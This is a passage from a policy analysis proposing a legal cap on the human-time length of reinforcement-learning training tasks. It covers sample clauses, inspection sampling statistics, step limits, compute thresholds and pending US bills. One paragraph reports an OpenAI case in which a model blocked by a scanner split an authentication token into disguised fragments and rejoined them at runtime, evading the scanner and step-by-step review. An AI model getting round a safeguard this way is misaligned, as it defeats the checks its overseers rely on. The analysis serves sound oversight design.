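- whether the limit binds every task or only a share of the training
- whether to exempt training that rewards each step on its own, as MONA does

The sample rule below is only an illustration, and its limit of eight hours is arbitrary.

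1. A developer may not use reinforcement learning on a task with a human time of more than eight hours.
2. A task's human time is the active working time in which half of qualified people would match the model's best score in training. Qualified people have three to eight years of experience in the field, are new to the project and use only tools on the regulator's list.
3. Pieces of work form one task if the score for one depends on the result of another, unless separate people could do them without exchanging information.
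4. The developer records every task it uses, with an estimated human time. An inspector tests a random sample of 200. The developer breaks the rule if more than six of them prove too long, or if it knew that any task was too long.
5. The rule does not apply where the reward for each step depends on nothing that happens after that step.

Clause 2 uses the median, so an inspector can stop every attempt at eight hours.

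The words "best score" rule out an artificially easy pass mark, but they can also make a legal task illegal during training. For example, the task of speeding up a program could begin at two hours but become too long when the model finds improvements that would take people 20 hours. The developer could avoid this by capping the reward at the level people reach in eight hours.

### The linked repairs and the long proof

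Task A, the series of linked bugs, takes a typical person six hours. It is one task under clause 3, because a person repairing one bug has to know what happened to the others. It is legal, but a poorly designed test could still fail it. If completion times varied as much as they did among METR's baseliners, about 64% of qualified people would finish within eight hours. If an inspector asked five people to do the task and required at least three to finish within that time, the task would fail about 24% of the time.

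Testing in two rounds makes such mistakes much rarer. First, five people attempt the task, and it passes if at least two finish within eight hours. Otherwise, 15 new people attempt it, and it counts as too long if fewer than five of them finish in that time. Task A would need the second round about 6% of the time and would almost never fail both rounds.

Task B, the proof that takes a person 40 hours, would almost always fail both rounds. It may still be legal under clause 5, depending on what "step" means. If a step is a complete reply, the proof is a single step and nothing that happens afterwards affects its score, so the exemption applies. If a step is a token, the score for the first token depends on thousands of later ones, so the exemption does not apply.

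Exempting the proof would fit the purpose of the cap, since the model cannot change its surroundings before the score arrives. But a developer might then have the model write one script that runs for hours, and call that a single step too. The drafters could prevent this by exempting only replies that run no commands.

Clause 5 also allows a critic that scores each step by predicting the final result, so an inspector would have to find out how the developer built the scorer.

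Human reviewers can also miss a problem that is spread across several steps. In a case OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked its long-running model from using an authentication token, a code that gives access to a system. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them while its program ran. A reviewer who saw each step alone might have approved all of them. Even MONA-style training could reinforce steps that a reviewer wrongly approved, so the exemption could require reviewers to see the whole attempt so far.

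### Testing a random sample

The table shows how often the two-round test would catch tasks of different lengths, assuming that METR's spread also holds for training tasks.

| True human time | Needs the second round | Fails both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6% | almost never |
| 8 hours | 19% | 1% |
| 12 hours | 52% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 76% | 66% |
| 24 hours | 95% | 94% |

A developer whose tasks all took exactly eight hours would have about two failures in a sample of 200, and would exceed the permitted six less than 1% of the time. If a tenth of its tasks took 16 hours and the rest were short, the inspector would find about 13 failures and would catch the developer about 98% of the time. If only one task in twenty took 16 hours, the chance of catching the developer would fall to about half. The test is therefore fair to developers near the limit, but it lets through small numbers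 of overlong tasks.

These figures assume that people fail only because they run out of time. In practice some would give up early, and short tasks would look long unless the inspector replaced those people. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the first round would cost up to $800,000.

The result also depends on how the inspector draws the sample. Suppose 1% of a developer's tasks take 40 hours, and each uses 50 times as many tokens in training as an ordinary task. If every task has the same chance of selection, a sample of 200 will contain about two of these long tasks, and the developer will pass. But the long tasks account for about a third of training tokens. Drawing tasks in proportion to the tokens spent on them better reflects what shaped the model, and the sample will then contain about 67 long tasks.

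The developer's list may also be incomplete. An inspector can draw the sample from the training logs instead, then compare the total computing work they record with the data centre's usage records. A large difference would suggest missing episodes. Each week, the developer could file a digital fingerprint of the logs, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The inspector would choose the random numbers used to pick the sample only after the filing, so the developer could not predict which tasks people would test.

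To repeat a task, people need the starting files, the exact instructions the model received, its tools and the scoring program, all in a working copy of the environment. To check clauses 3 and 5, the inspector needs the code that turns results into rewards, the discount factor, and records showing which episodes shared files or scores. Complete logs of some attempts would show whether the model did the work described on the label.

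Some tasks would be hard to repeat even with full access. If a developer trains a model on live conversations with customers, nobody can recreate those conversations exactly, so the inspector might have to rely on estimates. Training tasks can also contain trade secrets or customers' private code, so the people timing them might have to work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements.

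There is a precedent for letting outsiders see an AI company's confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a "deep-access investigation" in which METR staff spent months studying how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up the company's research. METR then published a redacted report. The investigation concerned the pace of research, not reinforcement learning horizons.

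According to LegisTrack, a website that summarises bills, a 2025 US Senate bill (S. 2938) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over material such as code, training data, model weights and architecture on request, or face stiff penalties. A horizon law could copy this power, but it should explicitly name training environments, reward code and episode logs, because a model's finished weights would not show how long its training tasks took people.

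### Adding a limit on steps or tokens

The harness can enforce a step or token limit in every episode with almost no overhead, while people can time only a sample of tasks. A law could combine the two methods by capping each episode at 100 steps and 250,000 tokens and also enforcing the eight-hour limit with the sample test.

Each limit would make the other harder to evade, because making steps larger does not reduce a task's human time, and understating the human time does not reduce the step or token count. The logs would also help the inspector choose extra tasks to test. If most one-hour tasks use about 30,000 tokens and one uses 200,000, its one-hour label may be wrong.

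Among the five tasks, the combination would forbid the simulated shop, which takes a person five hours but the model 365 steps. That is an improvement, because the shop rewards planning over a simulated year. The combination would also forbid the linked repairs, which take the model 150 steps, although a person can do them in six hours.

A softer version would treat the step limit as a presumption. A task of more than 100 steps would count as too long unless the developer paid people to do it and showed that they took less than eight hours. The developer would then not have to time every task. This version would allow the linked repairs, but also the shop, because people can do either in less than eight hours. A legislator mainly worried about planning in simulations would therefore need a hard step limit.

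### What existing laws and bills measure

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold based on training compute, which developers can work out before training. Osogami explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers who cross this threshold must, for example, provide technical documentation.

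A common estimate of training compute is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the threshold. The developer chooses *N* and *D* before training begins.

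No formula gives the human time for a task, so developers have to ask or time people, and two honest groups may get different answers. Compute is a better unit on this point because it can be calculated. Compute thresholds like 10^25 operations are arbitrary and lack scientific grounding, as Osogami notes, but an eight-hour limit would be just as arbitrary.

The most far-reaching recent US proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also uses compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

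The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the text lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence ...", and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. None of these five traits depends on how long a task is or how far ahead a system plans.

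*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, defines superintelligence to include systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This concerns what a plan could achieve, however long it takes. S. 2938 comes slightly closer to a horizon because its definition of superintelligence includes "long-term autonomous operation", according to Congress Docket, another website that summarises bills. That phrase describes a system in use and gives no number of hours.

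The Sanders–Casar bill has not become law. Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

A horizon cap could still fit into the system that Sanders and Casar propose. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public release. The department could require developers to state in those plans how long their RL tasks are and how they measured the length. The regulator would then have this information before training, while the tasks are still easy to change.

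### Eight hours as models improve

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). The best models would go from 40 hours in November 2026 to about 400 hours a year later and 4,000 hours, roughly two working years, in November 2028. An eight-hour cap would fall from one fifth of the best horizon to one fiftieth and then one five-hundredth.

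As the gap grew, companies would give up more by complying with the cap, particularly in AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A company that relies on such systems would gain a lot from training them on longer projects, so it would have a strong reason to look for a way round the cap.

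Legislators could set the cap at a fixed fraction, such as one fifth, of the longest horizon on METR's chart. The cap would then rise from 8 hours to about 80 in a year, so it would do little to stop training tasks from growing longer. Developers would also have a reason to inflate their results, since a longer measured horizon would raise everyone's limit.

A higher limit would also be harder to check. At 80 hours, one attempt takes two working weeks, and the first round of the sample test would cost up to $8 million instead of $800,000.

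Keeping the limit fixed and reviewing it on set dates seems better if the aim is to restrain training. Regulators could raise it gradually, as under Osogami's rule for deployed agents, if experiments showed that models trained on slightly longer tasks had not become more inclined to plan far ahead. The limit should not rise merely because models have become more capable.

### What developers disclose now

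No leading AI company is known to publish how long its RL tasks take people. In its July 2026 account of its long-running model, OpenAI reported that its models retained instructions less well on long rollouts (a rollout is a complete attempt at a task) and that it trained the new model to do better. It did not give the length of those rollouts in hours, steps or tokens.

Some published research is more specific. Li and colleagues give segment limits and summary counts, which let outsiders estimate the longest run in tokens, but not how long a person would need for the same work.

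Without this information, legislators cannot know whether an eight-hour cap would affect 1% of current training or most of it. A law could begin by requiring developers to disclose, for example, the share of RL tasks and of training tokens in each of four ranges: under one hour, one to eight hours, eight to 40 hours, and longer. OpenAI already uses an AI classifier to estimate human time for the research tasks its staff delegate, so a similar estimate for training tasks should be feasible. Errors would matter less than under a cap, because a task recorded at seven hours instead of nine would only be counted in the wrong range.

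Reward Reports, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, would cover what a measure of human time leaves out. Developers would explain which kinds of feedback an RL system receives, which measures of performance they considered, and why they chose its actions and rewards. The reports would also state when developers must update them as evidence about the system's behaviour comes in. Outside auditors could examine those design choices, and people could challenge them in court.

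For the simulated shop, a Reward Report could state that the only reward is the profit after 365 simulated days and that the discount factor is 1, and explain why the developer chose a full year. A regulator could then ask whether scoring each month separately would work almost as well. Reward Reports would not forbid any horizon, and a developer could leave out an awkward detail. An inspector could check the discount factor against the training code in minutes and get an exact number, whereas 20 people working for a day can only estimate a task's human time.
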